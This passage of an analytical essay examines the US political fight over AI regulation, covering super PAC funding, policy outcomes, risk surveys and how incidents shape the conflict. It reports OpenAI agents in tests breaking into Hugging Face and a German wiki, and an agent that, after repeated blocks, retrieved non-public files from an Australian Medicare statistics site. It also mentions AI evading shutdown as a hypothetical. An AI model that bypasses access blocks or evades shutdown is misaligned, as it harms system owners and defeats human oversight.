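The networks' campaign advertisements are even weaker evidence of what anyone believes. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA". Another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both candidates, McAdams through its Democratic arm and Gober through its Republican arm. The network can't sincerely hold both views of Donald Trump's movement, and its statements about the safety coalition may be no more sincere.

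### Who has the money

Money is easier to check than most other kinds of power because political committees have to report their income and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in income for the network's main super PAC in 2025. Andreessen's firm gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

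Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules. Its super PACs work alongside a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving the non-profit $20 million. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave the super PACs about $3.2 million more.

Each side is therefore right that the other's network is richly funded by a small number of people with a financial stake in AI. How much stronger one network is than the other depends on the measure. The table combines that tally and its companion, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, with figures from three Axios articles: *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

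| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash held by the lead super PAC, mid-2026 | $31.5 million | $0.5 million | 64 to 1 |
| Money the super PACs raised, from filings | $80.8 million | $12.9 million | 6.3 to 1 |
| Spending on congressional races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million | 1.6 to 1 |
| Money raised in total, as reported in June 2026 | Over $100 million | Over $80 million | About 1.2 to 1 |
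| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him | 0.6 to 1 |

A safety campaigner who reads only the first row will think the other side has sixty times as much money. That figure is accurate but misleading, because Public First's lead committee passes nearly everything it receives to its two sister committees. The filings also omit what the non-profit holds. Someone from Leading the Future who reads the total fundraising row could fairly conclude that the two networks are almost equal. Both would have a legitimate source, yet a survey would find that they disagreed greatly about who was stronger.

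None of these measures supports Steinhauser's statement that all the money is on one side. Perhaps he was exaggerating, or didn't count Anthropic as on his side. His claim was partly about lobbying, but it doesn't hold there either. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("The AI giants pour money into lobbying"), which draws on the Financial Times. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

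A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the same six months, and Microsoft spent about $5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Small groups like Encode have nothing comparable. But these companies also lobby on antitrust, privacy and taxes, so their totals don't show how much they spent opposing AI safety rules. Anthropic's lobbying may not all have been in support of those rules, either.

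The sums are also small by the standards of American elections. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races in 2026, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The two AI networks together accounted for less than 2% of that.

### What the money bought

Much of the networks' money went into a single primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written a New York bill on AI safety, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him, and Public First spent over half its congressional budget supporting him. He lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher. Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by $5 million, and a well-funded candidate can lose for many reasons, so safety campaigners who conclude from his defeat that Leading the Future can end a career may be overestimating its power. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue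 of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The November elections went badly for the industry's networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its largest general-election expenditure was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

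Public First has its own reasons to call it that, but the results make it hard to believe that the industry can decide who sits in Congress. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had made the opposite mistake to the one the theory describes, telling Sledge that they had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

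Before the 2026 elections, people had some reason to overrate Leading the Future, because its strategy was designed to make it look powerful. It modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network of super PACs, and employs one of the same strategists. Afterwards, a Fairshake spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

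White adds that much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from politicians' fear of them, so it is hard to say what an accurate estimate of their power would be. Suppose a legislator drops a safety bill because she wrongly thinks Leading the Future could defeat her. She has overestimated its influence on voters, but it did influence the bill. A researcher who measured power by asking who affected the decision would agree with her that the network is powerful. This kind of power can also disappear quickly, since legislators may stop dropping bills once they notice that the network loses close races.

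### Who won the policy fights

Policy outcomes are a more direct measure of each side's power, and neither side has won consistently. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Most of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

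In Congress, the pro-acceleration coalition tried to stop states from passing such laws at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A coalition that controlled the government would not lose a vote by that margin. But Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and lawmakers kept writing new versions of federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. A draft from June 2026 would have done this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

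The dispute over testing models before release has led to an arrangement that neither coalition asked for. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement, which looked like a victory for the pro-acceleration coalition. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

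In September the White House returned to voluntary promises when six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord contains no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

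The charge that the industry has captured the government is partly right. The administration chose a venture capitalist to advise it on AI, and its 2025 AI plan repeated many of the industry lobby's talking points, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Most federal safety commitments have been voluntary, as the companies wanted. But a captured government would be unlikely to force Anthropic, one of the leading companies, to withdraw its best products. A suspicious person could reply that Anthropic's rivals had captured the government, and the restrictions on OpenAI are only weak evidence against that.

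Sacks's claim about Anthropic's power is less well supported. State legislators introduced over a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from faked sexual images to health insurance, and the alliance against the moratorium included people who distrust Anthropic as much as they distrust any other AI company. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and may have helped it pass, but the evidence doesn't show that the company was mainly responsible for what the states were doing.

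### How far apart their beliefs are

The two stereotypes in this conflict are the "doomer", who thinks AI will kill everyone, and the accelerationist, who thinks the risk is imaginary. Many AI researchers seem to fit neither. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

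These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The respondents were researchers rather than lobbyists, so the survey can't be a benchmark for either coalition. But it does show that concern about extinction is common among people who have no stake in Anthropic's business, so the company didn't invent this concern, even if it is exaggerating the danger.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups spent weeks in 2023 reading and discussing each other's arguments.

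The two groups hardly changed their estimates. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The researchers also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. One of the best of these was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

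Weeks of good-faith conversation didn't reveal a hidden agreement about this risk, so someone who thinks the other side disagrees with her profoundly about it may be right. But the groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The worried participants gave a median probability of about 40%, and the sceptics about 30%. A campaigner who assumed that the sceptics saw no danger in AI would have been badly wrong. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous and how well people would adapt.

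The institute later checked some forecasts from an earlier tournament. In 2022, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. However, participants with more accurate near-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction in general, so the result didn't resolve the argument about risk.

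Few of the sceptics in the collaboration worked for AI companies or lobbied for them, so most had no reason to play down the risk. Their disagreement is therefore more informative about evidence than about politics. Lobbyists might disagree more than the participants did, or they might agree on more than they can safely admit.

There are signs of the second possibility on policy. Leading the Future argues for national AI standards and safeguards. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that combined the main demands of both sides. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. People who thought their opponents wanted only total freedom, or only a total ban, would not have bothered to draft it. The bill doesn't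 prove that either coalition would accept the bargain, because a group can favour "safeguards" in a mission statement and still oppose every actual proposal.

### Motives

The accusation that Anthropic seeks regulation for profit is partly testable. If the company wanted to crush start-ups through regulation, it should have supported rules that were expensive for them. SB 53 applies only to developers who train models with enormous computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals much more than a new company. Anthropic could still benefit if customers came to see it as the responsible choice, or if the rules slowed a competitor that had spent less on safety.

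It is unclear whether Clark was really "deeply afraid." His colleagues have given large sums to Public First, including $999,900 from one member of the technical staff, and people rarely give that much to a cause they privately consider nonsense. But these colleagues also own part of a company valued at nearly $1 trillion, and stricter rules might raise or lower its value. The public record cannot show how much they are motivated by fear and how much by financial interest, and both motives may be genuine.

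Greed explains little on the other side either. Brockman has an obvious financial reason to oppose strict regulation. But Amodei has nearly the same financial interests, since Anthropic is worth about as much as OpenAI, and he pays for the opposite campaign. If financial interest alone determined their politics, they should be funding the same super PAC. Something else must account for the difference, such as their beliefs about the risk or the kind of customers each company wants. Safety campaigners are right when they say that their opponents have a conflict of interest, but those who say that greed is the whole explanation have no good evidence for it.

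OpenAI's suspicion that competitors were secretly funding small advocacy groups remains unproven, but it was not absurd. Encode had taken Musk's side in a lawsuit, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic openly gave $20 million to Public First in February 2026. The idea of a well-funded network also has some basis, because one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has paid for a large share of AI safety work. But none of this shows that anybody directed Calvin or Johnston, and both dismissed the idea.

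Secrecy makes some of these charges impossible to check. Public First Action names few of its donors, and Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, names none. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, a practice that one watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. People who can't see where an opponent's money comes from will guess at the source, probably a sinister one, and the opponent's secrecy is partly to blame if they are wrong.

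### A direct test

To measure properly how the two sides see each other, a researcher could adapt the method of Fischer and colleagues' Swiss study. She would choose a few recent decisions, such as SB 53, the preemption bills and the rules on testing models. She would then list every organisation that lobbied on them, gave evidence or took part in negotiations, and interview the best-informed person at each. Suppose this gives her 90 organisations, with 30 in each coalition and 30 in neither.

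She should assign them to coalitions by their policy positions and by whom they work with, not by their own answers about who disagrees with them, because using those answers inflated the Swiss belief gaps. Anthropic would be hard to place by any method because it might cooperate with safety groups on state laws and with OpenAI on data centres. She would need to repeat the analysis with Anthropic in each coalition and then in neither. If the result changed, the devil shift she had found would depend mostly on one company.

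To measure errors about power, she could ask everyone which organisations had been very influential in each decision, then compare a coalition's answers only with those of the 30 organisations in neither camp. This leaves out the coalition's own answers and those of its opponents' allies, both of which weakened the Swiss benchmark. For example, 90% of safety groups might call Leading the Future very influential, compared with 70% of the organisations in neither camp. The standard error of that difference is

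√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30) = 0.1,

so a gap of 20 percentage points is only just large enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With so few organisations she would miss anything much smaller. The neutral group also needs care, because congressional staff may fear the super PACs as much as safety campaigners do, and the AI Now Institute is outside both camps without being impartial.

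To compare beliefs, she could ask each organisation to rate specific proposals and guess how its opponents would rate them. One proposal might be the power to block an unsafe model, rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). If safety groups average 9 and pro-acceleration groups average 4, the real gap is 5 points. If the safety groups guess that their opponents would answer 1, they think the gap is 8 and exaggerate the disagreement by 3 points. She should also have them guess their own allies' answers, for comparison.

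The researcher can't observe motives, but she can ask about choices that reveal something about them. Drawing on the Senate draft, she could ask each organisation whether it would accept federal preemption in return for binding safety tests. Each would answer in confidence and predict its opponents' answers. A safety group that expects every pro-acceleration group to refuse, when half would accept, has misjudged them in a way that matters. If Congress later votes on such a deal, the researcher could check whether the organisations did what they said they would.

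Recruiting participants might be the hardest part. Groups that have received subpoenas for their correspondence will hesitate to tell a stranger which organisations they work with, and a company involved in several lawsuits will want its lawyers to read the questions first. One possible solution, suggested by the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, is for two researchers whom the opposing coalitions trust to design the survey together, publish the method in advance and keep individual organisations' answers private.

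## What a contested AI event could do to the conflict

A contested AI event is an incident whose facts, causes or lessons opposing coalitions dispute. Such an event could leave the two sides of the AI conflict further apart, although people on both sides can hope that events will settle it. A safety campaigner may think that one serious accident would convince everyone, and an executive may think the same of a few more years without one.

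Several events in 2026 might qualify. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, its agents (AI systems that can act on a computer by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Australians learned that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. The same month, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew a great deal of attention. Nobody seems to have surveyed the two coalitions before and after any of these events, so the evidence is mostly public statements.

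### How an event could harden the conflict

A contested AI event could harden the conflict. Its causes would be unclear, so each side would interpret it through its existing beliefs. One side would then lose something, such as a bill or a product launch, and remember the loss. Each side would take the other's response as proof of bad faith and carry the dispute to new venues, until both saw compromise as surrender.

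The Hugging Face incident shows that causes can stay unclear even after an investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents' behaviour was unintended, that they lacked the safeguards it uses in public products, and that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that may have been impossible. An opponent of regulation can conclude that OpenAI designed a test badly and should fix it, while a safety campaigner can conclude that capable models will attack strangers' computers if a task is hard enough.

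The published reports couldn't settle this. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained that two reports described the agents' instructions and scoring incentives without releasing them. METR, an independent evaluator, said it was an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

Plenty of evidence suggests that people interpret events through their beliefs. Writers who opposed sanctuary cities, for example, fitted the shooting of Kathryn Steinle into a story they were already telling. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even one of the most informative events seemed unlikely to bring the two groups much closer together.

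The gap can grow even when nobody reasons badly. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds on a claim are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a campaigner puts the odds that AI companies can't control their agents at 4 to 1 (80%), and a sceptic puts them at 1 to 4 (20%). If both give a break-in a likelihood ratio of 3, they move to 12 to 1 (92%) and 3 to 4 (43%), and the gap between them falls from 60 percentage points to 49. But the sceptic may think the break-in was equally likely either way, because the company ran the test without its usual safeguards. The sceptic then stays at 20% while the campaigner moves to 92%, and the gap grows to 72 points.

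The claim about loss has less support. In one survey about New York's fracking dispute, people who had lost were more likely to misjudge influence, but this was a correlation, and for AI policy the claim is conjecture. It also isn't obvious who loses after an incident. A company may face new rules while its critics think it got off lightly, and both remember the outcome as a defeat.

Experiments on motives make it plausible that each side would see bad faith in the other's response, but in AI policy some of the suspicion has a basis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, which is narrower than denying that any executives had. People who now doubt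 the company's disclosures may be drawing on this experience rather than misjudging its motives.

An injured party doesn't always infer bad faith, either. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His company had worked closely with OpenAI to understand the attack. His response fits the idea that contact prevents errors about motives, but he may also have had business reasons to be polite.

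Disputes spread to new venues. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Casar called for mandatory safety testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation (The National, 2026). It is less clear whether this spread makes people misjudge each other more. The Swiss study linked venue shopping to a larger power gap, but its measure was doubtful and the result fragile.

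The claim that compromise comes to look like surrender is mostly conjecture. It fits the theory of polarization entrepreneurs, who lose their best issue if the parties settle, and negotiators sometimes worry about what their allies will think. But nobody has followed a policy conflict through all six steps after an event. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, all six would happen only about 26% of the time, though the conflict could still harden in some other way.

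### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public files from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

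| Period | Length | Who was responsible for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the government, on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email until the prime minister told the public, on 24 September | 14 days | The government |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

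OpenAI and the government hardly disagreed about the facts. The company told officials it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that he knew of no individuals who had been affected (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026).

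OpenAI and Albanese described the cause differently. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that let the model give the server instructions without a password. Albanese described an agent that met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". Both descriptions are accurate, but the first emphasizes a flaw in the government's server, while the second emphasizes OpenAI's loss of control over its agent. Two parties who trusted each other less could have argued about this for months.

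Albanese told Sam Altman he was angry about the delay and about the email to a public mailbox. At the press conference, he didn't accuse OpenAI of a deliberate cover-up. A journalist suggested to him that people might wonder about the timing, since the breach helped his argument for AI rules. Albanese replied that he had been establishing the facts.

Australian experts went further than the government. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’* (2026) reports that they called for urgent regulation and that some wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Apart from OpenAI, the pro-acceleration coalition seems to have said little about the breach. That doesn't show that its members agreed with the government, because a company's intrusion into a health portal is a poor occasion to argue against rules.

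The government toughened its position but didn't change direction. As Pearlman points out in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Albanese was already arguing for safeguards. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider criminal law reforms. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

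OpenAI also shifted its position. Lexie White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, who had defended the company's subpoenas against its critics a year earlier, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. He admitted that OpenAI should have told the government sooner and promised to report incidents immediately. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna welcomed these commitments but noted that they came "only when a parliament asked for them".

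The dispute spread to data-centre approvals and technology relations with the United States, which both came under closer scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. Still, the company and the government moved closer together on incident reporting.

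This case is a fairly mild test of the argument for hardening because the facts were clear, the harm was small and the company admitted its mistake. If an AI agent had shut down a hospital and patients had died, an apology might have become evidence in court. Australia's proposed criminal offence could also give companies more reason to say nothing until their lawyers have finished reviewing what happened, although it would also give them a reason to prevent harm.

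### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reported 169 million views by 13 September. A view may only mean that someone scrolled past, so these figures don't measure how many people he persuaded.

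Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it hard to argue that he exaggerated the danger to raise the value of his shares, as people can always argue when Anthropic's leaders warn about AI.

Several people at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. To paddo, this meant that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

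That seems only half right. Amodei and Coxon agreed that the danger was serious, but they disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic held back. Amodei told CNN that if the company went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Coxon responded to this kind of reasoning while answering questions on X a week after resigning, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. He thought a company shouldn't join a race even if the race is inevitable, and that Anthropic had largely provoked the latest one. He also thought its leaders were too wary of the American and Chinese governments to believe negotiation was possible.

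Coxon was therefore accusing Anthropic's leaders of something like a devil shift towards governments, since he thought they underestimated the chance of a deal. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows what the two governments would agree to in a serious negotiation. Coxon's own view of Anthropic's power is also open to question. He held the company largely responsible for a race among some of the richest companies in the world, much as David Sacks had held it mainly responsible for a wave of state laws. But Coxon had worked at two of those companies, so he had better evidence than most critics. He said OpenAI had to drop projects such as Sora, its video generator, because Anthropic was pushing so hard.

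The pro-acceleration coalition again seems to have said little, at least prominently. There is no well-known reply from Sacks, who had attacked Jack Clark's much less dramatic essay the year before. One sceptical response was Bolt's (2026) *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall. Its headline also included the words "Just Got a Lot More Complicated", and Townhall's tags for it included "AI fearmongering", the same charge Sacks had made against Anthropic.

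Public positions on the main question barely moved. Anthropic kept building, Coxon kept objecting, and nobody prominent on the other side is known to have changed their mind. Most visibly, the event exposed a disagreement within the safety coalition.

An investigation would have done less to settle this dispute than it did in Australia. Forensic experts could find out from the Medicare server which files the agent had read. They could also check whether Anthropic cuts corners, if the company gave them access. But Coxon's central warning was about what future AI systems may do, which nobody can confirm or refute from a company's records.

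### Why an event might not harden the conflict

The Medicare breach suggests that some events are too clear to argue about. OpenAI couldn't plausibly deny that its agent had entered the portal, and the government had no reason to claim that patients' records had leaked when they hadn't. The two sides could still have fought over the lesson, but they agreed on a modest one, that companies should report such incidents quickly.

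An event can also split a coalition instead of uniting it against an enemy. Coxon's resignation set people who want AI companies to stop against others who want to make them safer from within. A split like this could make a deal with the other side easier, because people who want moderate rules no longer have to speak for people who want a halt. It could also make one harder, if the moderates fear that their former allies will call them traitors.

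Finally, an event might make the fight too damaging for either side to continue. This resembles the "hurting stalemate" that researchers who study collaborative forums have proposed but hardly tested. Before the 2026 midterms, Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the two AI coalitions were already approaching this point, whether or not they realised it.

Leicht, who writes about AI politics, expected voters to care more and more about AI's effects on jobs and children. Unions, child-safety groups and populist politicians would then take over the debate, and both the safety coalition and the pro-acceleration coalition would lose influence within their own political camps. He therefore wanted the two coalitions to make a deal before that happened. Under this deal, federal law would override some state AI laws, as the industry wanted, and in return Congress would pass narrow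 but strong safety rules for the most advanced models.

Dean Ball, a writer on good terms with the technology industry, had already proposed a version of this, but Leicht thought it offered the safety coalition too little. Writing California's SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, because the coalition already had SB 53 and didn't expect to lose it. Leicht wanted at least light pre-release testing of models or some minimal regulation of their developers. The safety coalition would have to promise not to load the bill with unrelated demands. He thought the talks should start in private, and that groups whose allies were suspicious could voice mild objections in public while telling congressional offices they wouldn't fight the bill.

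Leicht's diagnosis is almost the opposite of the devil shift when it comes to power, since he thought both sides were too confident of beating each other. His sequel, *The Devil You Know*, also offered a less psychological explanation for Sacks's attacks on safety advocates. No Republican senators belonged to the AI safety movement, so attacking it carried little political risk, while attacking people who worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party. If Leicht is right, the attacks are weak evidence of how malicious Sacks believes safety advocates to be. But they still do damage, because safety advocates who think they are sincere have reason to retaliate.

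He reports most of the objections to his proposal himself. Some safety advocates wanted to wait for the midterms, believed public opinion would protect them, or thought their donors could match Leading the Future. Others feared their allies would punish them for negotiating if the talks failed. People on the other side asked why they should compromise when they had all the leverage.

The advocates who wanted to wait look fairly sensible in hindsight, though waiting hasn't produced a federal safety law. Leicht warned that Leading the Future could frighten congressional offices into cutting off safety groups, and called the possible effects devastating. The network then did badly in the November elections, so he probably overestimated its power. But public dislike of data centres hurt the industry more than arguments about advanced AI did, much as he had predicted, and his bargain was realistic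 enough that Senate negotiators were working on something like it in September 2026.

People outside the two coalitions have a more serious objection. A parent who wants a state law regulating chatbots for children could lose it in a deal that two small groups negotiated privately. She would have good reason to feel betrayed, and Leicht concedes that lawmakers might notice the deal and block it. Such a deal could reduce hostility between the two coalitions but create a new conflict with everyone they had left out.

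Leicht also doubted that alarming incidents would help the safety coalition much, because he expected public alarm to lead to laws about the most visible harms instead. Australia's response to a minor breach is some evidence against this. The government announced plans for independent testing of advanced models, which is close to what safety campaigners ask for. But these are still plans, and the politicians who made them were already preparing AI legislation.

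### Agreeing on procedures before an event

Before a contested AI event, neither side knows which of them it will embarrass, so both have some reason to want a fair procedure for investigating it. Afterwards, a company with damaging records will resist an investigation, and a campaigner with a good story may not want one either. This is a good reason to settle the rules early, although nobody has tested whether doing so reduces the devil shift.

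One option is for the two coalitions to agree on who will investigate, with each vetoing candidates for a small panel until they have five or six names that both accept. They would also have to agree on what the panel could see, because even an impartial panel could leave both sides unsure what happened if it lacked the relevant records. Casar's letter is a useful guide because it lists what he still didn't know about the Hugging Face incident, including whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action its models took, how it had classified their risks, and whether it had the required safeguards in place before the test.

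Official investigators don't automatically solve the problem. The Australian taskforce included Services Australia, the agency whose own portal and inbox were involved in the incident. The government published its review's recommendations but not the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. People who suspect that officials are protecting themselves therefore can't check whether they are right. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

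Shared reporting rules would be easier to set up. If companies had to notify an affected government within 72 hours of discovering a breach, OpenAI would have had to contact Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. Companies would also need a duty to monitor their agents, because the rule would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. It took weeks to do so, and found the breach only by reviewing billions of past runs. The rule should also name a person or office to contact, since an email to a general inbox would otherwise comply.

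Prompt reports would remove one reason for suspecting a cover-up. They would also make many more incidents public, most of them minor, and a campaigner could present the growing list as proof that companies had become more reckless when they had only become more open. The rules should therefore require companies to say how many agent runs they checked, so that people could calculate the incident rate.

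The two sides could also register forecasts in advance, though this wouldn't guarantee agreement. In the earlier example, the campaigner and the sceptic drifted apart because they disagreed about what a break-in meant. If each had written down beforehand how likely a break-in was with and without safeguards, the sceptic would have found it harder to decide afterwards that he had always expected it. The campaigner would have had to say which results would make her less worried.

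Forecasts about opponents might be more useful because they would test the devil shift directly. Before the next incident, safety groups could predict whether the company responsible will report it on time, publish the agent's instructions and support a legal duty to report. Companies could predict whether safety groups will wait for the investigators before demanding a ban. A single incident would show very little, but if safety groups gave companies an average 30% chance of reporting on time and 14 of the next 20 reports were on time, the groups would have been much too pessimistic.

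Someone who benefits from the conflict could still reject the panel that her own side had approved, or ignore her own forecast, but everyone else would notice more easily.

### Telling hardening from convergence

To measure an event's effect, a researcher would need to question the same people before and after it. She would also need to know how fast their views were already changing, since the AI conflict was becoming more heated before any of these incidents. She could then look for the following signs.

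| What to observe | Sign of hardening | Sign of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the event after investigators report | Each side keeps its own version | Both accept the main findings |
| Guesses about what opponents want | They become less accurate | They become more accurate |
| Estimates of opponents' influence | They move away from a neutral benchmark | They move towards it |
| Explanations of opponents' response | More unsupported claims of greed or panic | More reasons that opponents would recognise as their own |
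| Choice of venue | More lawsuits and rival bills | Joint support for one bill or procedure |
| Treatment of people who negotiate | Their allies shut them out | Their allies tolerate or join them |

After a serious accident, the signs of whether the two sides are converging may conflict. They might agree completely about the facts but think much worse of each other, or disagree more about policy while understanding each other better. In the break-in example, the gap between the campaigner's and the sceptic's estimates grew to 72 percentage points, but if each could state the other's estimate correctly, neither would be exaggerating their disagreement. A new law doesn't prove that the sides have converged either, because one may have imposed it on the other.

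Researchers could look for some of these signs in Australia, where the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027 and OpenAI has promised to report incidents immediately. Before the bill appears, they could ask Australian safety campaigners whether they expect OpenAI to support making that promise a legal duty, and ask OpenAI what penalties it thinks the campaigners would accept.
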